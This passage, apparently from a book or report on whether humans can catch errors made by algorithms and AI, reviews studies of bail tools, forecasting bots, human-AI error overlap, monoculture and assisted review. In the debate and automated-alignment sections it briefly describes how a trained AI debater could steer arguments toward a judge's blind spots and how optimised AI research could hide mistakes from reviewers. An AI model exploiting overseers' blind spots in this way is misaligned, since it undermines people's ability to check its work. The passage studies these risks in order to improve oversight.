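The New York algorithm was a research model, and most tools that courts use are much simpler. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a common American bail tool, adds up points for nine factors. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared its recommendations with the decisions of judges who did not use it. The judges could choose only between a signature bond and a small or large cash bond. The PSA had the higher error rate because it more often marked people as likely to reoffend when they did not, and so it recommended cash bail more harshly than necessary. The New York result therefore does not show that algorithms in general outperform judges.

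The tools also make many errors that someone would need to catch. One common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a random person who went on to offend than to a random person who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. In one systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73. Even a tool scoring 0.73 ranks more than a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order.

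Court data have another weakness, known as the omitted payoff problem. Researchers see a judge's decision but not the prediction behind it. A judge who jails a low-risk offender may have misjudged the risk, or may have wanted to punish a serious crime. The problem is smaller in New York bail cases, because the law limited judges to predicting how defendants would behave before trial. In sentencing, judges also consider punishment and deterrence, so it is much harder to tell whether a decision that doesn't match the risk is an error. Outcome data may also be wrong. Rearrest is a less reliable measure than failure to appear in court, because it depends partly on where the police patrol and many crimes are never recorded.

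Laboratory studies avoid these difficulties. Volunteers read the same short description that the algorithm receives, estimate how likely the person is to reoffend, and earn more money for better predictions. Their predictions don't send anyone to jail, so every outcome is known and only accuracy matters. In a well-known study of this kind, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found that people without legal training predicted about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. But these volunteers learned after each case whether they had been right, which judges rarely learn. In studies without immediate feedback, people were considerably less accurate.

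Laboratory experiments also change the task in two ways. Their case descriptions contain only a few relevant facts, which helps volunteers because they have no rambling police report or emotional victim statement to distract them. But the descriptions also leave out anything the algorithm lacks, which puts volunteers at a disadvantage because they can never spot a decisive fact that the algorithm doesn't have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from both settings is mixed, with people sometimes matching the algorithm and sometimes doing worse. Because the two changes have opposite effects, researchers can't simply adjust a laboratory result up or down to estimate how judges would do in court.

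### Forecasters and bots

Formulas and risk scores use a few recorded facts. Current AI systems can read documents and search for information, so they can compete with people on open-ended questions that once seemed to need human judgement. Forecasting is a good test because we eventually learn who was right, and the test doesn't require decisions such as whether to jail someone.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The questions are about events in the following months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round. They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

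The summer lead is a statistical tie. Its p-value was 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 93.5 percent of the time. The teams may still differ slightly in skill, in either direction. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The choice of bots mattered even more, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. An organisation that picked an average bot would have got much worse forecasts than the summer result would lead it to expect.

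Other contests gave similar results but had weaker designs. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had rated the best models equal to superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. It does not apply to the Metaculus team contest, where the professionals competed in the same season as the bots.

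The gap between human and AI forecasters closed partly because people work slowly. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He has come to think that people often use intuition because a full analysis would take too long. Preseen's system also had facts that human forecasters lacked on two questions, because it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one and followed Vatican newsletters for the other. But AI forecasters cannot open some web pages that people can read, and a person who checks those pages might find something decisive.

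### Judging research proposals

People still did better than AI models on a task where no later event shows which answer was right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Such judgements matter for oversight because developers hope to automate safety research, and a person or an AI system will have to decide which projects to pursue.

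An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had given the two proposals scores at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about both. The proposal that researcher scored higher counts as the right answer.

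Other researchers agreed with these answers an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. The other models ranged from about 41 percent to a little over half, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

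The human lead should be interpreted cautiously because the right answers are human opinions. A model with better judgement than these ten researchers would be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with them. The 77 percent also applies only to unusually clear cases. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another on 53 percent of comparisons, barely above chance. These scores are also rough. Baig and colleagues got 83 percent with a more common method that covered only 50 of the pairs, and each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

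Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which is clearly noise. In 23 percent, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21 percent they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Faster or better-rested researchers might still have disagreed for these last two reasons.

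The models were inconsistent too. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A formula of the kind Meehl studied always gives the same answer to the same facts, but a language model's answer can change with irrelevant details such as the order of the texts. The old argument that machines outperform people because they are consistent is therefore weaker for language models.

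### Why average accuracy does not show who catches errors

All these comparisons ask who is right more often. An overseer has a different job, which is to notice the particular cases where the machine is wrong. Suppose a machine decides 100 cases and gets 90 right. Two reviewers, working alone on the same cases, would each get 80 right:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Both machine and reviewer right | 70 | 80 |
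| Only the machine right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the reviewer right | 10 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 10 |

On average, reviewers A and B are both ten points less accurate than the machine. But A is right on every case the machine gets wrong, while B is right on none of them. The correction rate is the share of the machine's errors on which the human answer is right, so it is 100 percent for A and zero for B.

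The Metaculus result is limited evidence that human and AI forecasters make different errors. Wilson notes that the professionals' lead was small relative to how much the gap varied from one question to the next, so each team must have done better on some questions, even though they tied overall. But de Neufville lists overconfidence, mistakes with probability and missed connections as typical faults of AI forecasters that human forecasters also have. Human reviewers may miss errors that come from weaknesses they share with the AI.

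Even Reviewer A may not improve the results. A disagrees with the machine in 30 cases and is right in only 10 of them. Unless A can tell those 10 from the other 20, the power to override the machine risks making the results worse. If A used it in every disagreement, the number of correct answers would fall from the machine's 90 to A's 80.

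## Mathematical models of when a fallible reviewer helps

A reviewer who is wrong more often than a machine can still do more good than harm. For example, a reviewer who overrides the machine in every disagreement might correct 10 errors and introduce 20. If an uncorrected machine error does three times as much harm as a wrong override, those overrides prevent 30 units of harm and cause 20. The value of a fallible reviewer therefore depends on which cases the reviewer gets wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

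### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues measured how far human and AI errors overlap on tasks that resemble checking AI systems. They collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some asked whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task, and others tested factual or cultural knowledge. In July and August 2026, 416 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, gave 35,613 judgements. Each question received nine judgements, three from people working alone and three under each of two kinds of AI assistance. The researchers treated the most common answer among three people as the answer of a human committee.

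The study defines two quantities, where Pr stands for the share of all questions:

opportunity: Ω = Pr(human right and AI wrong)

risk: R = Pr(human wrong and AI right)

For unassisted committees and Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, the results were:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% (Ω) | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% (R) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

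If the committee's answer always replaced the AI's, accuracy would fall to 65.3 − 15.5 + 12.7 = 62.5 percent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 percent. The correction rate is the opportunity divided by the AI's error rate, 12.7/34.7, or about 37 percent.

That rate is much lower than the committee's overall accuracy because people and the AI tend to get the same questions wrong. If their errors were independent, the committee would be right on 62.5 percent of the AI's errors, the same as its overall accuracy, and the opportunity would be 0.625 × 34.7 = 21.7 percent. The actual opportunity is 9 points lower, a gap that Shi and colleagues call the excess joint error. It probably arises partly because some questions are hard for everyone.

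The AI's accuracy of 65.3 percent is not typical of AI systems, because the researchers deliberately chose hard tasks. They kept only datasets on which a trial model scored below 70 percent, and rejected one on which it scored 96 percent. The raters were ordinary paid participants, not trained overseers. The study is better evidence about how human and AI errors overlap than about how often an overseer would find an AI error.

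### When replacing the AI's answer pays

Suppose the committee's answer always replaces the AI's. Questions that both get right make no difference, and neither do those that both get wrong, provided that one wrong answer is as bad as another. Let *m* be the cost of an AI error that nobody corrects and *w* the cost of a wrong override. Replacement pays when:

Ω × m > R × w, that is, when m/w > R/Ω = 15.5/12.7 = 1.22

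For the reviewer to help, an uncorrected AI error therefore has to do at least 22 percent more harm than a wrong override. In many safety tasks it probably does, since failing to notice that a robot is about to start a fire is worse than stopping the robot needlessly.

Results differ greatly between the tasks behind this average. On one group of household-robot tasks, the committees rightly refused 48 dangerous tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet rightly refused only two that the committees accepted. The committees' mistakes were mostly overcautious. They refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused one safe task that they accepted. In total, the committees were right in 49 of these disagreements and wrong in 17, so replacing Sonnet's decisions with theirs is better even if a missed AI error does only about a third as much harm as a wrong override. On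 58 test questions about bias and fairness, however, the committees scored 37.9 percent and Sonnet scored 84.5 percent. Replacing Sonnet's answers there would be justified only with a strong reason to think its errors are much more harmful than the committees'.

The break-even point also rises as the AI improves. Write *p* for the AI's accuracy, *c* for the correction rate and *h* for the share of the AI's right answers that the committee also gets right. The threshold is then:

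R/Ω = p(1 − h) / ((1 − p)c)

In the study, *h* was about 76 percent. If people with the same *c* and *h* checked a tool that was right 90 percent of the time, as Nevada's contract with Google requires, the threshold would rise from 1.22 to about 5.8. At 99 percent, it would be more than 60. Real referees would have other rates, but any reviewer whose abilities stay the same becomes a worse substitute for the machine as the machine makes fewer errors.

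Reviewers of an accurate machine therefore need to override selectively. The same calculation applies, but only to disagreements where the reviewer overrides. Someone who overrides only for reasons as decisive as Meehl's broken leg can improve decisions even if a wrong override does as much harm as a missed machine error, because nearly every override is right.

### What AI assistance did to human corrections

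Shi and colleagues tried two ways of using AI to make human reviewers more useful. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason, and the person chose. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Overall human accuracy hardly moved. It went from 62.5 percent to 61.7 with the suggested answers and to 64.5 with the smaller questions. But people did worse where the AI was wrong and better where it was right. The values of Ω and R for assisted committees in this table follow from the published rates:

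| Committee | AI model | Correction rate | Ω | R | Break-even ratio R/Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | Sonnet | 36.7% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 1.22 |
| With suggested answers | Sonnet | 20.6% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 1.5 |
| Unassisted | Gemini | 36.2% | 13.2% | 14.2% | 1.08 |
| With smaller questions | Gemini | 21.8% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 0.87 |

The suggested answers made the committee a worse replacement for the AI, since a missed error now has to do 1.5 times as much harm as a wrong override for the committee to break even. The smaller questions lowered the correction rate almost as much as the suggested answers did, but they also cut wrong overrides by more than half, so the break-even ratio improved.

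Whether this second kind of help is worth having depends on how harmful a missed AI error (m) is relative to a wrong override (w). In units of the harm from one wrong override, the net benefit of replacing Gemini's answers is 13.2(m/w) − 14.2 for unassisted committees and 8.0(m/w) − 6.9 for assisted ones. The two are equal when m/w is about 1.4. Above that ratio, unassisted committees provide the larger net benefit, even though the help makes committees more accurate on average.

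One question shows how an AI's notes can stop raters from correcting its mistake. Raters chose between two chatbot replies about the harmful effects of music, and the right answer was the one that the original user had preferred. That reply ended by asking about a film the user had watched. All three unassisted raters chose it. Another three read Sonnet's notes, in which the question about a film was described as seeming out of place, and all three chose the other reply. The raters could not see the earlier conversation, so they could not check whether the film had come up.

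The paper calls these comparisons observational because its records do not establish that people were randomly assigned to each kind of help. The assisted groups may therefore have differed from the others to begin with. The assistants also lacked web search on two datasets where the comparison models had it, which may explain why the suggested answers lowered accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26.3 points. But corrections fell with both methods and both models, so the decline is unlikely to be due to a single method or model.

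### Choosing between the human and the AI answer

Shi and colleagues also tested a method they call routing, in which people and the AI answer separately and a program chooses between their answers. The simplest rule chose the answer given with more confidence. Another chose the human answer whenever the AI's confidence fell below a fixed level, and a third used both confidence scores to estimate how likely each answer was to be right.

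Routing scored 0.3 points below the better single source on average across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and answer source, even with the best rule for each combination chosen after the results were known. Some combinations gained. The best rule for Sonnet and unassisted committees reached 68.0 percent across all 3,163 test questions, one point above Sonnet alone, but perfect selection would have reached 79.1 percent.

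Routing fails because confidence is a poor predictor of who is right. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, and the AUC for agreement within the human committee was only 0.64. The AI's confidence was also often high when it was wrong. In 39 cases from the dangerous robot tasks, a committee got the answer right while Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, and the confidence rule kept Sonnet's answer every time. With Gemini, the rule that used both confidence scores never chose a human answer, so it missed all 418 available corrections.

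These results weaken the claim that human limits make oversight worthless, since people were right on more than a third of the AI's errors. They also show why that knowledge may go unused. An organisation that cannot tell good overrides from bad ones has to accept both or neither, and which is better depends on the cost ratio.

### Why noise averages out and shared bias does not

A human committee's reliability depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose three raters answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With five raters, this rises to 83.7 percent. If the raters all err on the same questions, the majority is right 70 percent of the time however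 many there are.

Most groups fall between these extremes. For example, each rater might be right 90 percent of the time on easy questions, which make up 60 percent of the total, and 40 percent of the time on misleading ones. Individual accuracy is again 70 percent, but a majority vote of three raters raises it to only 72.4 percent. On the misleading questions, voting lowers accuracy from 40 to 35.2 percent, because adding raters makes the popular mistake more likely to win.

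For numerical judgements such as sentences or scores, the error equation from *Noise* leads to the same conclusion. If *n* people judge independently and someone averages their answers, then:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²/n

In the earlier example of two judges, bias² was 1 and noise² was 2, so a single judgement had an average squared error of 3. Averaging ten such judgements would lower the error to 1.2, and averaging more would never bring it below 1.

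The distinction matters in RLHF, where developers train a model on many people's ratings. If tired raters sometimes choose the worse answer at random, more ratings will reveal the general preference. But if most raters prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, more ratings will train the model to sound confident more reliably. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can produce such systematic errors even in methods designed to help people check more capable AI systems.

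Random error is also easier to deal with than systematic error in debate, a proposed form of oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the human judge's answers as partly random. Asking the judge enough times overcomes this randomness, but if people are systematically wrong about something, the debate has to rely on different questions.

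The post considers a judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. Even a judge who is right on 99 percent of ordinary questions offers little protection if a trained debater steers every argument towards the other 1 percent. The proposed remedy lets the opposing debater change the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of the questions, so that a claim wins only if its argument survives those changes. This still requires knowing how often people err on the questions that a debate produces.

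Training an AI to satisfy reviewers could make this problem worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Even a small blind spot could then account for most of the remaining errors.

Real groups of raters are never fully independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a formula for the number of independent judges that a group is worth:

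effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The average of ten people's judgments contains about as much information as the average of five independent judgments if ρ is 0.1, or three if ρ is 0.3. The formula does not measure how often a majority vote is right.

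Noise is therefore a smaller problem than bias wherever an organisation can average several judgements, as it can when people rate training data. Noise does not itself improve decisions, though. A committee of three consistent people with different knowledge would do better than three people who know the same things and whose judgements vary with their mood. When a single referee decides a benefits claim, there is no averaging to reduce the noise in that referee's judgement.

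### How a better algorithm can lower the quality of decisions

Courts, employers and benefits offices usually decide separately, without averaging their judgements. Some writers think varied human judgement still protects people, because one decision-maker may accept someone whom another has wrongly rejected. If all decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture, they share its mistakes.

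*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluators or an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's evaluators, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

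The total quality of the people hired can be higher if both firms use the less accurate humans. When the firms share a list, the second firm must take the algorithm's second choice whenever the first has hired its favourite. With separate lists, the second firm often still gets its own first choice. The result requires two conditions:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is still better on average than the second choice on the same list.
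- The firm that chooses second does better, on average, if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking and so was more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt regardless of what the other firm does, even though both would be better off if neither adopted it.

An invented example shows the trap. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to an employer. Human evaluators put the best one first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm does so 59.5 percent of the time. The chance of any particular ranking falls by a constant factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order: 2 for the humans and 2.15 for the algorithm. This is the Mallows model, one of the standard ranking models in the paper. A firm's average gain from its hire is then:

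| | Other firm uses humans | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses humans | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 1.233 each. They would each have got 1.241 if both had kept their human evaluators.

The loss is less than 1 percent, and both firms gain from sharing the algorithm once it is slightly better and puts the best candidate first about 61 percent of the time. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one case with three candidates, total quality was about 4 percent lower than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552. But they also found that if some workers cost more than they produce, the loss can be large enough to turn a positive total into a negative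 one.

The effect also depends on the kind of errors that evaluators make. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard description of noisy ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, because the second choice on a list is as good as the first choice from a new ranking of the remaining candidates. So the theorem shows that a more accurate tool does not always improve decisions overall, but it does not show that society usually loses by adopting one.

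### Whether variety protects the people who are rejected

Critics of monoculture worry more about the rejected applicants than about the firms' losses. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures the problem by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if failures were independent. Suppose a claimant has a 5 percent chance of a wrong refusal and can ask for a second review. If the second reviewer errs independently at the same rate, the chance of two wrong refusals is 0.05² = 0.25 percent. If both reviews use the same tool and it repeats its error, the chance is still 5 percent, so the ratio is 20.

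In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often. Sharing an underlying AI model did so only in some cases, depending on how the developers had adapted it.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that in hiring, variety among algorithms changes who is excluded without reducing the number. (Raghavan also helped prove the 2021 theorem.) They imagine three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. If nothing is known about the algorithms, every ranking of the candidates is equally likely.

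With a shared algorithm, there are six possible rankings. C ends up jobless in the two that put C last, so the chance is 2/6, or one third. With separate algorithms, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C misses out in these cases:

1. The first firm to hire puts A at the top, which happens in two rankings, and the second firm puts B above C, which happens in three. That makes six pairs.
2. The first firm puts B at the top and the second puts A above C, which makes another six.

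The chance is 12/36, again one third. Two jobs for three people leave one person without work, whatever the firms use to choose.

This is a good answer for hiring, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that variety would help more people if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but object that this assumes extra jobs. Benefits decisions differ because a claimant who meets the legal conditions does not take the payment away from someone else, so a second independent review can reduce the number of people wrongly refused. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice, which also differ from hiring, to later work.

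Even without a fixed number of places, variety alone does not reduce the average number of errors. Independent referees who each err 5 percent of the time would make about 50 mistakes in 1,000 appeals. A single tool with a 5 percent chance of misreading the relevant statute would usually make none and occasionally get all 1,000 wrong, which also averages 50. Variety lowers the risk of getting every case wrong at once, but it lowers the number of final errors only if claimants can get another opinion or officials compare the rulings. A shared error, however, can be ended by correcting the tool once. Hedden and Raghavan similarly think discrimination may be easier to detect and remove in a single algorithm than in many separate decisions.

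### What the reply concedes about information

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. If evaluators err independently, a market with many of them holds more information about each candidate than any single algorithm does. They discuss a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which the chance that only the best candidates find work approaches certainty as the number of firms grows, but only if very large errors are rare enough. If such errors are common, a bad candidate needs just one of them to get a job, and variety makes hiring random. Advocates of varied human judgement therefore have to show that people's errors are mostly moderate as well as different.

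The reply gives several objections to using such models to defend human judgement. People do not err independently. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. Firms can also profit by looking for good candidates whom the common algorithm overlooks, which limits the damage from sharing it. In one class of models, the firms' best possible combined result is at most twice what they achieve when they choose their own methods. A benefits office has no such incentive to find the people its tool wrongly rejects.

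Hedden and Raghavan's main objection is that a single algorithm can contain the variety, as an ensemble does by combining many algorithms, for example by averaging their scores. In their simulation of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms did worst when they shared one noisy estimate of each candidate, better with separate estimates, and slightly better again when they all shared the average of those estimates. The ensemble did best because every hiring decision used all the information, while a firm relying on its own estimate used only part of it.

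They doubt that building such an ensemble is practical. Combining hiring managers' judgements would require asking each manager about the candidates, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Even if the ensemble combined only algorithms, a developer may not find it worthwhile to collect every kind of data that separate firms would have used.

Variety also helps people learn which decisions were right. If everyone follows one algorithm and it underrates a type of candidate, nobody hires those candidates, so nobody discovers the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that in a simple model with two options, over a long period, separate groups that don't share information are more likely to reveal which option is better. The New York bail study relied on this kind of variation, because its method required lenient judges as well as strict ones.

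This is perhaps the best argument for human inconsistency, but the benefit does not depend on judges being tired or moody, because an algorithm can deliberately try options that look slightly worse, as Google does with search results. Courts, however, would find it much harder to justify releasing or jailing people as an experiment.

### Whether several AI systems could replace human variety

An ensemble is useful only if its members make different mistakes, and current AI models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same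 wrong answer when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had picked applicants at random. Not all of that gap comes from shared error, because 20 accurate firms would also all reject people unsuited to the job.

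Voting among models can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model was right 90.5 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The vote missed some of these answers because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, since the group included weaker models and identifying the best model requires a test.

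Hossain and colleagues found the same problem when AI models judged which of two answers was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an average error correlation of 0.56, so by the formula they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Spiro reported a higher correlation, 0.77, for the forecasts of three older models. Part of that figure comes from how Spiro measured errors, because on yes-or-no questions any two forecasters who avoid extreme answers miss in the same direction. The comparison with human forecasters may therefore exaggerate the difference.

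Developers can make a panel of judges more varied by mixing different kinds of models. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate than one of the mixed group (93.3 percent against 91.5 percent), so adding variety does not always make a panel more accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies the theoretical limits of training accurate predictors that do not fail together.

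People's errors may differ more from an AI model's than another model's errors do. In the study by Shi and colleagues, errors had a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, but 0.41 between people and either model. Always choosing the better answer would have given 78 to 79 percent accuracy for people paired with one model, against 74.9 percent for the two models together. Unassisted human committees also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, despite being less accurate than Gemini overall. This supports keeping human judgement alongside several AI systems, at least on tasks like these, although a correlation of 0.41 means that people's and models' errors still overlap considerably.

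That advantage can disappear if people stop judging independently. Ten referees who each read the file alone will form partly different judgements on a difficult point of law. If all ten start from a draft by the same tool, they may accept the same mistake, as the assisted committees more often did. Hiring more referees would then help little, because their errors would be more correlated.

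## Experiments on whether people catch an AI's errors

Someone who would have noticed an AI's mistake alone may miss it after seeing the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues found signs of this. Their assisted committees corrected about two fifths fewer of the AI's errors than unassisted committees, but the groups may have differed from the start. Randomised experiments avoid this problem because chance decides who gets which advice. Researchers can also plant errors, so they know what a reviewer should have caught.

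### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as Nevada's referees do.

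The researchers compared each combination of people and AI with whichever did better alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI's help 69 percent. The help made people much more accurate, but the result counts as a loss because the AI was more accurate alone.

The differences below are in Hedges' *g*, which, like *d*, measures them in standard deviations. A negative value means the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

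| Results included | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People more accurate than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI more accurate than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, so the AI usually helped. But when the AI was better than the people, working with them usually lowered its performance.

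In an experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people working with an AI did better than either did alone. The experiment used the same design as the one on hotel reviews, and the AI was again right 73 percent of the time. People were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI's help, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, overseers will find it hardest to spot the AI's errors on tasks where the AI is better than they are.

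An essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 similarly concluded that where AI alone is consistently better than people, it is also better than people and AI together, according to Medical Economics. Such findings support the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's case for deferring to AI.

But the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular workplace, because the results varied greatly and almost all of the variation came from real differences between the experiments. The comparison also uses hindsight, since an organisation often doesn't know whether its staff or its AI would be more accurate on its own cases. And the experiments mostly used measures such as the share of right answers, which ignore how much harm each error does.

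The studies also end in June 2023, so they are not direct evidence about the models that organisations use now. Newer models beat people at more tasks, so we would expect more losses if the old pattern holds. But only three of the experiments divided the work in advance so that the AI did only the parts it was better at. Their average gain was small and could easily be due to chance.

People can also fail to benefit from AI because they trust it too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions, more information about the patient, or both. The AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but the information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgement. Both can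 draw on the same image, so a radiologist who makes this mistake counts the same evidence twice when the AI agrees.

### Teachers checking wrong grades

The direction of an AI's error can affect whether people correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a grade that was always wrong. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a score of 5 out of 10, and a list marking each of the five answers right or wrong. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had.

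They also varied the student's work. If four answers were right, the fair grade was 8 and the score was too harsh. If only one was right, the fair grade was 2 and the score was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. The average distances were:

| | Score labelled as a colleague's | Score labelled as an AI's |
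|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

For harsh scores, the remaining unfairness was 22 percent larger under the AI label after adjustment for differences between the teachers. Without that adjustment, the averages differ by about 14 percent. Lenient scores showed no clear difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores.

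The main problem was that people tend to stay close to the first number they see, whoever supplied it. Even when the teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh score, their grades were off by an average of 1.4 points, almost half of the original error. They had a list showing which answers were right, so they needed only simple arithmetic to work out the fair grade. The AI label made the problem somewhat worse for harsh scores.

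Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to the teachers' belief that a harsh AI must be competent. The evidence for this is weak. The teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade, and on average they thought the AI less able than a colleague, even when it was harsh. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. These differences are uncertain, but they give no reason to think that people who are comfortable with technology make better overseers.

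If benefits referees behaved like these teachers, they would be slower to correct a wrongly refused claim when the refusal came from an AI than when it came from a colleague. One experiment about school exercises is not enough to conclude that they would, but claimants need referees to catch wrong refusals.

### Physicians given wrong advice

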